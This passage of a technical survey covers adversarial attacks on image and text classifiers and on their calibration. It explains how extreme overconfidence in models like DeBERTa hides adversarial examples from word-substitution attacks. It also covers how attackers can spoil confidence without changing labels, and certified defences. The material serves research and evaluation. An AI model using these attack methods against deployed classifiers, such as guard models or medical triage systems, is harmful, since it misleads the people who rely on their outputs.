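The method spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. If the group is underconfident, the target goes back up, though never above 100%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value used for CIFAR-10, the target for a group with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points per pass. If the gap stayed the same, the target would reach 90% after 200 passes.

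The table gives the ECE on clean images and on images with ordinary damage. The "one group" method adjusts a single target for all images without using the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-10, damaged | ImageNet, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 4.3% | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
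| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The grouping clearly helps, most of all on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though another ranking of difficulty might have worked as well. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AR-AdaLS had no advantage over temperature scaling (an ECE of 14.2% against 14.0%) unless it repeated the attacks during training, which lowered its ECE to 13.2%.

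This is evidence of better calibration, not greater robustness. AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images, and Qin and colleagues do not report the resulting networks' accuracy under attack. Fu and colleagues tested a network trained on clean images with ordinary label smoothing and found almost no robust accuracy, so there is little reason to expect much robustness from AR-AdaLS. The link between calibration and robustness across inputs also does not carry over to whole models. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training can help or harm calibration, depending on which models one compares.

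### How extreme confidence can hide adversarial examples

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) showed how calibration can distort the measurement of robustness. Its main example was DeBERTa, a language model trained to label film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. The model labelled 89.0% of clean reviews correctly, with a mean confidence of 97.1%. Dividing its scores by a small temperature raised the mean confidence to 99.98% without changing any predicted label.

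They ran four attacks from a standard library. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, and DeepWordBug makes small spelling changes. In the last column of the table, the attacker first recalibrates a copy of the overconfident model, uses the copy to search for adversarial reviews, and then submits them to the original.

| Attack | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, confidence raised | Accuracy, attack on recalibrated copy |
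|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

The two models give every review the same label, so any review that fools the original model also fools the overconfident one. The overconfident model was no more robust, and the attacks had failed to find the adversarial reviews. The results were similar for two other language models (RoBERTa and BERT) and on two other data sets. On news articles, accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 31.6% to 84.8%.

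The attacks fail because they use changes in the model's probabilities to choose their edits. TextFooler and PWWS estimate how much each word matters from how much the output changes when they alter it, and they edit the most important words first. Suppose the correct label leads by 3.5 in raw score. Removing one word lowers the lead to 3.0, and removing another lowers it only to 3.4. The confidence falls from 97.1% to 95.3% in the first case and to 96.8% in the second, so the attack ranks the first word as more important. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 35, 30 and 34, and all three probabilities round to exactly 1 in single precision, which leaves the attack no basis for ranking the words.

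Raina and colleagues checked this by comparing how the attacks ranked the words in each review before and after the change in confidence. The rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two classes and exact arithmetic, rescaling would not change the ranking, so rounding is probably the main cause of the low correlations.

Extreme underconfidence also interferes with attacks, though less. Raising the temperature until mean confidence was 50.00007% increased accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 21.0%, and under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%.

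ECE gives little warning of the problem. Raina and colleagues list an ECE of 48.8% for the original model and 51.3% for the overconfident one, but neither figure is consistent with their reported accuracy and confidence. By the bounds on ECE, the original model's ECE must be between 8% and 14%, and the overconfident model's about 11%. So the two models may have nearly the same ECE, even though one looks three times as robust under TextFooler. The attack depends on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, which ECE doesn't measure.

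### Overconfidence by accident

A developer can create this illusion unintentionally. Raina and colleagues tried a recent form of adversarial training that rescales every gradient to the same length before updating the model. The resulting model had a mean confidence of 99.97% and an apparent accuracy of 56.5% under TextFooler. Its accuracy fell to 18.4% when the attacker recalibrated the model first. Without the rescaling, mean confidence returned to 97.0%. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training produced the illusion too, with an accuracy of 47.2% before recalibration and 18.8% after. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as a model fits its training data, while rescaled gradients keep pushing the scores apart.

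Recalibration made almost no difference to models adversarially trained without this step. One of them had 19.9% accuracy under TextFooler both before and after recalibration, so it kept its small advantage over the original model's 17.8%.

Gradient masking is the general name for effects that deprive an attack of useful gradients while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Extreme confidence is only one cause, and newer work on images continues to find cases:

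- *TRADES.* *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs had much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, while others with the same settings and a different random seed did not. In the affected runs, Square Attack did better than PGD although it uses no gradients, which is a typical sign of masking.
- *Ballot readers.* *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballots. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero, but one network kept 16% under an attack that used cross-entropy.
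- *Masked inputs.* *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that resisted standard gradient attacks but had near-zero accuracy when the attack used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

### Rescale before testing

Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation. The evaluator fits a temperature on clean labelled data, attacks the rescaled model and tests the resulting examples on the unscaled model. This takes little work, and against a model behind an online service it requires only ordinary-looking queries. Adversarial examples borrowed from another model were much less effective. Reviews that TextFooler altered to fool the original DeBERTa lowered the accidentally overconfident model's accuracy only to 52.5%.

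The evaluator should also check that the fit has worked. For the extremely underconfident model, the fitting procedure left mean confidence at 50.00004%, and accuracy under DeepWordBug stayed at 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered accuracy to 22.0% but took many more queries.

Attacks on images can avoid the problem by using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, like the one in AutoAttack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that such losses use only some of the scores, which may weaken the attack, so it makes sense to run more than one attack.

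The same caution applies to claims that temperature itself creates robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training image classifiers at a high temperature produces very large gains against gradient-based attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports better results, including against TextFooler, and attributes them to a temperature that varies with the model's uncertainty. A model trained at a high temperature develops large gaps between its scores, so it becomes extremely confident if the temperature returns to 1 for testing. Part of the reported gains could therefore come from masking.

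But some of the benefit can be real. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated it before the attack. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the model trained at a temperature of 1, and its clean accuracy was one point lower.

### What good calibration can establish

Calibration on clean data can't show whether a model is robust. Temperature scaling never changes a predicted class, so it leaves true robust accuracy the same, but it can change clean ECE widely. For the film-review model, clean ECE approaches about 11% as the temperature approaches zero and 39% as the temperature grows without limit. At the fitted temperature, the model's mean confidence is 90.4%, close to its accuracy of 89.0%.

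Calibration also doesn't guarantee stable decisions near the decision boundary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that small shifts in probability can flip individual decisions there without increasing the overall calibration error. *CalCErt* (2026) points out that a model that stays calibrated under attack can still misclassify the attacked inputs, because it only has to lower its confidence to match its lower accuracy.

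One recent result seems to contradict this. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guard models, which judge whether another model's answer is safe, and counted how often rewording an answer flipped the verdict. For answers with a safety score between 0.25 and 0.75, temperature scaling reduced the flip rate of one family of guard models from 50% to 3%. But the paper also notes that temperature scaling keeps the boundary at 0.5, so it can't have prevented any flips.

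The likely explanation is that different answers fell into the middle range. Suppose the range first contains 10 answers, 5 of which flip. If a higher temperature moves in 150 more answers that don't flip, the rate drops from 50% to 3%, but the same 5 answers still flip. Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give similar scores to reworded answers. This training did change verdicts and lowered ECE by up to 40%, but the rewordings were natural paraphrases, not attacks.

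## Can calibration be attacked, and can it be guaranteed under attack?

An attacker can ruin a model's calibration without changing any predicted class. Label agreement is then perfect and accuracy is the same as on clean images, but the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

### Changing the confidence but not the class

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attack can make a model's confidence less reliable. The attack pushes correctly classified images towards the decision boundary, which lowers the model's confidence, and misclassified images away from it, which raises the confidence. No image crosses the boundary, so accuracy stays the same while the Brier score gets worse.

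Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a model with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$. The worst outcome is 100% confidence in every wrong answer and the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$, in every right one. The ECE is then

$$(1-q) + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

This limit is 99.1% for their CIFAR-100 network, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy. They tried four attacks on the network, all versions of Square Attack that use only the model's outputs.

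| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Raise every confidence | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Lower every confidence | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Move each confidence to a random value | 51.4% | 55.8% |
| Lower it for right answers, raise it for wrong ones | 50.2% | 60.6% |

The last attack took about 73 queries per image on average. It produced an ECE far below 99.1%, but ECE cannot exceed 61.7% when accuracy is 88.1% and mean confidence is 50.2%. The attack therefore made calibration almost as bad as it can be at that mean confidence.

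Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For images with about 90% confidence, a ten-point reduction took 8.5 queries on average, and an increase of similar size took 36.5. The softmax scale partly explains this difference, because going from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4.

Detectors of adversarial images also did worse against these attacks. One detector, SpectralDefense, had an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-100 for the ordinary Square Attack but 0.72 for the version that maximises miscalibration. On traffic signs, it still detected the PGD version almost perfectly. A perturbation budget of 0.05, which Obadinma and colleagues describe as low, is nearly 13/255, well above the usual 8/255.

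Emde and colleagues used smaller budgets and compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Their attacks raise or lower the probability of the true class or the predicted one. The table gives the calibration error of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, computed with equal-count bins.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
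| Lower the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the true class | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |

The ordinary network's calibration error rises most, from 3.70% to 47.23%, when the attack lowers the probability of the true class, which reduces confidence in right answers and tends to raise it in wrong ones. The adversarially trained network was already underconfident, so its calibration error rises most, from 9.03% to 13.54%, under the attack that lowers all its confidences.

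Adversarial training therefore limits how far an attack can move the confidence, but the final error isn't always lower. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the worst of the four attacks left the adversarially trained network with an error of 25.6%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary one. The 18.8% may be too low, because each attack stops once a step changes the predicted class, which probably happens early for a fragile network. An attack that took smaller steps near the boundary could produce a larger error.

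An attacker has to know the true class to target it. The attacks on the predicted class need no label, so anyone who can compute or query the model's outputs can use them.

### Who is harmed

Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that sets interest rates from a model's predicted risk of default. Suppose an attack makes the model predict a 5% risk for loans that default 10% of the time. The lender expects 50 defaults in every 1,000 loans and gets 100. If the attack makes the model overestimate the risk, the lender sets its rates too high and loses customers. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal either problem.

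Monitoring calibration helps, but it also gives attackers a new target. Someone who wants to disrupt the lender can spoil the calibration figures so that staff take the model out of service to investigate.

Medical triage has a similar weakness if a hospital accepts the model's confident diagnoses and sends doubtful cases to a doctor. An attacker can raise the model's confidence in a wrong diagnosis so that no doctor reviews it, or lower its confidence on every case so that the doctor has to review them all. Attacks can also mislead people who see the confidence scores. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust in a model and their performance when working with it.

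### Defences without a guarantee

Temperature scaling lowered the CIFAR-100 network's clean ECE to 3.4% but didn't help under attack. The strongest attack in Obadinma and colleagues' comparison still raised ECE to 64.3%. Adversarial training kept ECE under attack to 43.1% but lowered accuracy by nine points. Training specifically on calibration attacks was less effective, with an ECE of 50.4% under attack.

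The attack raised ECE much less for three robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, from 14–19% to 21–25%. But their accuracy was only 62% to 69%, compared with 88% for the ordinary network.

The best result for the ResNet-50, 21.8%, came from compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose. It raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident and that most of the damage comes from lowered confidence.

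A low ECE is not enough to judge such a defence. A model with 88% accuracy that reported 88% confidence for every image would keep an ECE of zero under any label-preserving attack, but its confidence would not help users decide which answers to check. A defence that compresses the confidences makes a model more like this one, so its evaluation should include the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

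### Bayesian networks and attacks on entropy

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it, which is meant to express uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested whether this averaging offers some protection, using handwritten digits and attacks limited to a straight-line distance of 2. One of the attacks is designed to maximise the entropy of the output rather than to cause a mistake, though it may still change the predicted class.

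Their main defence treats the attacker's choice as random. For each training image, it draws an attacked copy from a distribution of attacks and lowers the average loss over these draws. Standard adversarial training instead uses a single worst-case copy. The "mixed attacks" version draws from several attack types and settings.

| Training of the Bayesian network | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: PGD | Accuracy: entropy attack | Cross-entropy: clean | Cross-entropy: PGD | Cross-entropy: entropy attack |
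|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 16.33 | 0.41 |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 14.90 | 3.24 |
| Mixed attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 2.88 | 0.43 |

Bayesian averaging alone gave almost no protection against PGD. Training on mixed attacks helped a great deal against it and preserved five more points of accuracy under the entropy attack. But cross-entropy under the entropy attack was no better than for the undefended network, so the quality of the probabilities didn't clearly improve. The comparison with adversarial training also favors the new method, because the baseline trained only on one-step attacks.

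Arce and colleagues' test of selective prediction is more encouraging. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, attacked the digits to make the network wrong and uncertain, and attacked the clothing to make the network look certain. They discarded the half of the images with the highest predictive entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. At every attack strength, training on mixed attacks gave higher accuracy than their two methods for inferring the original image at test time.

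### What randomized smoothing guarantees

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack within a given budget can do, including untried ones. Emde and colleagues obtain their certificates from randomized smoothing, which works on large networks without knowledge of their architecture.

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but mostly overlaps the old cloud. The share of copies in each class can therefore change only by a limited amount. If the winning class has a share $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

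$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64.

A similar result limits the confidence. Let $z$ be the average probability of the predicted class over the noisy copies. Under any perturbation of length at most $R$, it stays between

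$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) - R/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) + R/\sigma\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, a confidence of 90% can fall to 78.3% or rise to 96.3%. More noise narrows this range but also makes the images harder to classify.

The exact shares and averages are unknown in practice, so Emde and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. A certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the model abstains when the evidence is too weak. The budgets are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.5 covers every attack of this kind only up to about 2.3/255 per pixel value.

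### The certified Brier score

The certified Brier score is the highest top-label Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) that an attacker could produce within the certified ranges. The class certificate ensures that right answers stay right and wrong answers stay wrong, so the attacker controls only the confidence. The gap for a right answer is largest at its lowest possible confidence $l_n$, and the gap for a wrong one at its highest possible confidence $u_n$. The attacker can choose each independently, which gives

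$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big].$$

Here are three hypothetical predictions, with ranges calculated for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$.

| Prediction | Clean confidence | Certified range | Worst confidence | Squared gap, clean | Squared gap, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.90 | 0.783 to 0.963 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 2, right | 0.80 | 0.634 to 0.910 | 0.634 | 0.040 | 0.134 |
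| 3, wrong | 0.70 | 0.510 to 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.490 | 0.717 |

The average rises from 0.18 to 0.30. If the ranges are correct, no attack within the radius can produce a higher score on these predictions.

Emde and colleagues found that the certified score at a radius of 0.25 was about twice the clean score for lightly smoothed ImageNet models. For heavily smoothed models it was less than 50% higher than the clean score, but these models had worse scores at small radii. These figures cover only images whose class the method can certify at the given radius, so the guarantee excludes any image whose label an attacker might flip.

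### Why the worst-case ECE is harder to find

The same confidences don't always give the worst ECE, because within a bin, a right answer with low confidence can partly cancel a wrong answer with high confidence.

With three equal-width bins, divided at 1/3 and 2/3, the same three predictions have a clean ECE of 0.13. At the confidences that maximise the Brier score, the ECE is 0.33, because predictions 1 and 3 share the top bin and their calibration errors partly cancel. The attacker can raise the ECE further by lowering the confidence of prediction 3, which is wrong, from 0.70 to just under 2/3, so that it is alone in the middle bin. Prediction 2 falls to 2/3 and stays in the top bin with prediction 1, which is at 0.783. The ECE is then 0.41, the highest possible, even though the attacker has lowered the confidence of the wrong prediction.

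The attacker therefore has to choose a bin for every prediction as well as a confidence within it. Three predictions allow only four possible assignments here, but if each of 2,000 predictions can reach two bins, there are $2^{2000}$. Emde and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. Let $c_n$ be 1 if prediction $n$ is right and 0 otherwise, let $a_{n,m}$ be 1 if the prediction goes into bin $m$, and let $z_{n,m}$ be its confidence there. The program maximises

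$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m \Big|\sum_n a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\Big|.$$

Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and its certified range. The solver temporarily lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. It then alternates between improving the assignments, improving the confidences and increasing the penalties for broken constraints. It handled 7,000 predictions and 15 bins in under two minutes and found errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent on a smooth version of ECE did.

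Unlike the certified Brier score, the result isn't a guarantee. Emde and colleagues call it approximate because the solver may miss the true maximum, so a worse ECE could exist within the certified ranges. The actual worst case could also be milder than the result, because a real attacker may not be able to push every confidence to the edge of its range.

### Training against attacks on calibration

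Adversarial calibration training fine-tunes a smoothed, adversarially trained network for ten more epochs. Its attack maximises either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE, instead of the usual cross-entropy. The method then trains the network on the attacked images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The table gives the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10. At each radius, Emde and colleagues compared only models within three points of the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of images with a provably correct prediction at that radius.

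| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning on Brier attacks | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ECE attacks | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

The gain is under one point at the two smaller radii and reaches eight or nine points at the larger ones. Some of it may come from selection, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting model and each method and reported the best calibration. But they found that further fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training didn't match these results. They also found gains on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, but the gains on ImageNet were only one or two points.

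Even the improved figures are too high for a lender or hospital to rely on. At a radius of 0.5, which is small by CIFAR-10 standards, the possible calibration error is still above 40%.

### CalCErt

*CalCErt* tries to avoid the cost of smoothing and retraining. It takes any pretrained classifier whose gradients are available and limits the calibration error in each confidence bin. If $A_k$ and $P_k$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in bin $k$ under attack, the proposed bound is

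$$|A_k - P_k| \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R.$$

The first term is the calibration error measured on clean images. The second allows for chance error, where $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin and $\alpha = 0.05$ is the accepted probability of a mistake. In the third, the Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which the confidence can change as the image changes, and $R$ is the largest straight-line distance the attack can move the image. The method uses only images far enough from the edges of a bin that, by this estimate, an attack can't move them into another one.

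For a bin with a clean error of 0.04, 200 images and $L_k = 1.2$, a budget of 0.1 gives $0.04 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.26$. The chance term, 0.10 here, shrinks slowly, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 4,600 images in one bin. Bounding the true calibration error, without bins, is even harder. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples for a certified bound of about 0.02, even without an attack.

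On eight sets of medical images from the same sources as the calibration data, CalCErt's coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99, compared with roughly 0.35 to 0.5 for the two alternatives. Coverage here is the share of bins in which the measured error stayed below the bound under the noise and attacks tried. But the bounds were loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller vision transformers tested. Loose bounds make high coverage easy to reach, since a bound of 1 would have 100% coverage. On three data sets with a shift between calibration and test images, coverage for a ResNet-18 fell to between 0.23 and 0.57.

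CalCErt also approximates the Lipschitz constant by the size of the gradient at the clean image. A real Lipschitz bound has to hold everywhere within the budget, and the gradient at one point can be far smaller than that bound. Suppose a two-class model has a score lead of 8, and so a confidence of 99.97%, and the lead falls by 100 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. The gradient of the confidence is only about 0.03, so the third term for a budget of 0.1 is 0.003. But an attack of that size lowers the lead to −2 and the probability of the original class to 12%. The same effect makes very confident models look robust to gradient attacks.

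The inequality behind the second term covers only chance differences between samples drawn in the same way, while an attack that flips labels can lower accuracy by much more than chance would. The bound therefore makes sense only if the attack leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. The coverage figures are useful experimental results, but they don't establish a guarantee against every attack.

### Conformal prediction under attack

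Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds on average over images and doesn't require calibrated probabilities. For each image in a held-out set, the method computes a score, which is one minus the model's probability for the true label. It then finds the value $Q$ that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new image, the set includes every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least $1-Q$. If $Q = 0.85$, the output (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) gives a set with the first two labels.

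The guarantee requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. An attack breaks that condition. It lowers the probability of the true class, so the sets leave that class out too often. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attack the held-out images too. If both groups are attacked in the same way, the 90% guarantee holds again. A stronger attack on the held-out images makes the sets larger and raises the coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label. In their theory, this shifts the range of test attacks for which coverage stays close to 90% but does not widen that range.

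They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, using a budget of 8/255 for the held-out images.

| Training budget | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Mean set size, test attack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
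| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

Without adversarial training, the method achieves close to 90% coverage by listing eight of the ten classes, which gives the user very little information. Adversarial training at 4/255 reduces the average set to 4.38 labels, and training at 8/255 reduces it to 2.71, with similar coverage.

The even smaller sets in the last two rows are suspicious because coverage there rises as the attack gets stronger and is lowest against the weakest attack. Networks trained on single-step attacks can remain vulnerable to smaller perturbations, and Qian and Xing used a single-step attack for training, the held-out images and testing. A multi-step attack would show how much of the reduction in set size is real. It would also test the coverage, since the 90% guarantee doesn't extend to an attacker who uses a stronger method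 than the one applied to the held-out images.

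## What does agreement cost in standard accuracy, and can the cost be reduced?

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary classifiers of the same design. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their accuracy is about eight percentage points lower on average, though the gap is smaller for the best recent models. Researchers disagree about whether some gap is unavoidable. So far, more training data has reduced the gap the most.

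### How large the cost is now

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboards, using the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or with a similar one if no figure existed.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same or similar architecture | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture only |
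|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, largest pixel change 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, largest pixel change 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These figures measure the accuracy lost to robust training as a whole, of which an agreement penalty is only one part. They also average over models published since 2018, and the newer ones are better. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. On the other hand, many of the robust models were trained on extra or generated images that the ordinary networks did not have, so the figures understate the loss.

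The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Bunzel instead lists a modified version of that network as the most robust. It adds a step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. The modified version reached 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 73.1% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. RobustBench accepts such adapted attacks alongside AutoAttack so that new defences can't succeed merely by suiting the standard test.

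The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's list, a large transformer (Swin-L) with the MeanSparse step, has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures, 79.7% and 62.3%, for a robust Swin-L without MeanSparse on a sample of 1,000 images.

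The leaderboards no longer show the best results. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large vision transformer (ViT-L/2) that reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 94.8% of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a widely used model that RobustBench lists for comparison, but lower than the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifiers.

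Across models, accuracy and robustness often rise together. The four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested rank in the same order on both measures, from a ResNet-101 (71.0% and 42.2%) up to Swin-L. The dispute is about what happens when the architecture and data stay the same and only the demand for robustness increases.

### A data set where the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

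With $p = 95\%$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

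Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This is tiny compared with the natural spread of 1, but it moves the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign, so the classifier that relies on it still has 95% accuracy.

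No cleverer combination of the features escapes this. Consider inputs where the strong feature is $+1$ and the weak features look as they do for $-1$. In clean data, these inputs come from the label $-1$, in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the label $+1$, in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. Answering $+1$ on them adds 19 times as much to robust accuracy as it takes from clean accuracy, and no other kind of input offers a better rate. Hence

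$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big).$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 95%, which a classifier can achieve using only the strong feature. The bound applies to every classifier, so more data cannot raise these limits.

The classifier that uses only the strong feature also has perfect label agreement, and if it always reports 95% confidence, it is calibrated on both clean and attacked inputs. It loses only the 4.87 points of clean accuracy that the weak features would have added.

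How far this result applies to photographs depends on what the attack does to the evidence. On a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong label by 18 in log-odds, and the strong feature favours the right one by only 2.9. Someone who knew the data perfectly, but did not know about the attack, would change their answer too. Agreement is a sensible goal when the attack leaves the most probable class unchanged, but here the attack changes it.

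### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in common image data sets don't overlap in this way. They measured the distances between images of different classes and found that even the closest pairs were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart.

If that is so, an accurate and robust classifier exists. For any input $x$, let $d_c(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of class $c$ in the data set. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest distance. For a cat photograph from the data set, the distance to "cat" is zero and the distance to every other class is more than $2\varepsilon$. An attack moves the input by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes each distance by at most $\varepsilon$. The distance to "cat" is then at most $\varepsilon$ and the others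 are still above $\varepsilon$, so the prediction stays the same.

This argument shows that the data do not force a trade-off, but it doesn't show that any training method can avoid one. The classifier needs the correct labels of the test images, which a real classifier has to work out. Finding the nearest neighbour in pixel space is a poor way to recognise objects in new photographs.

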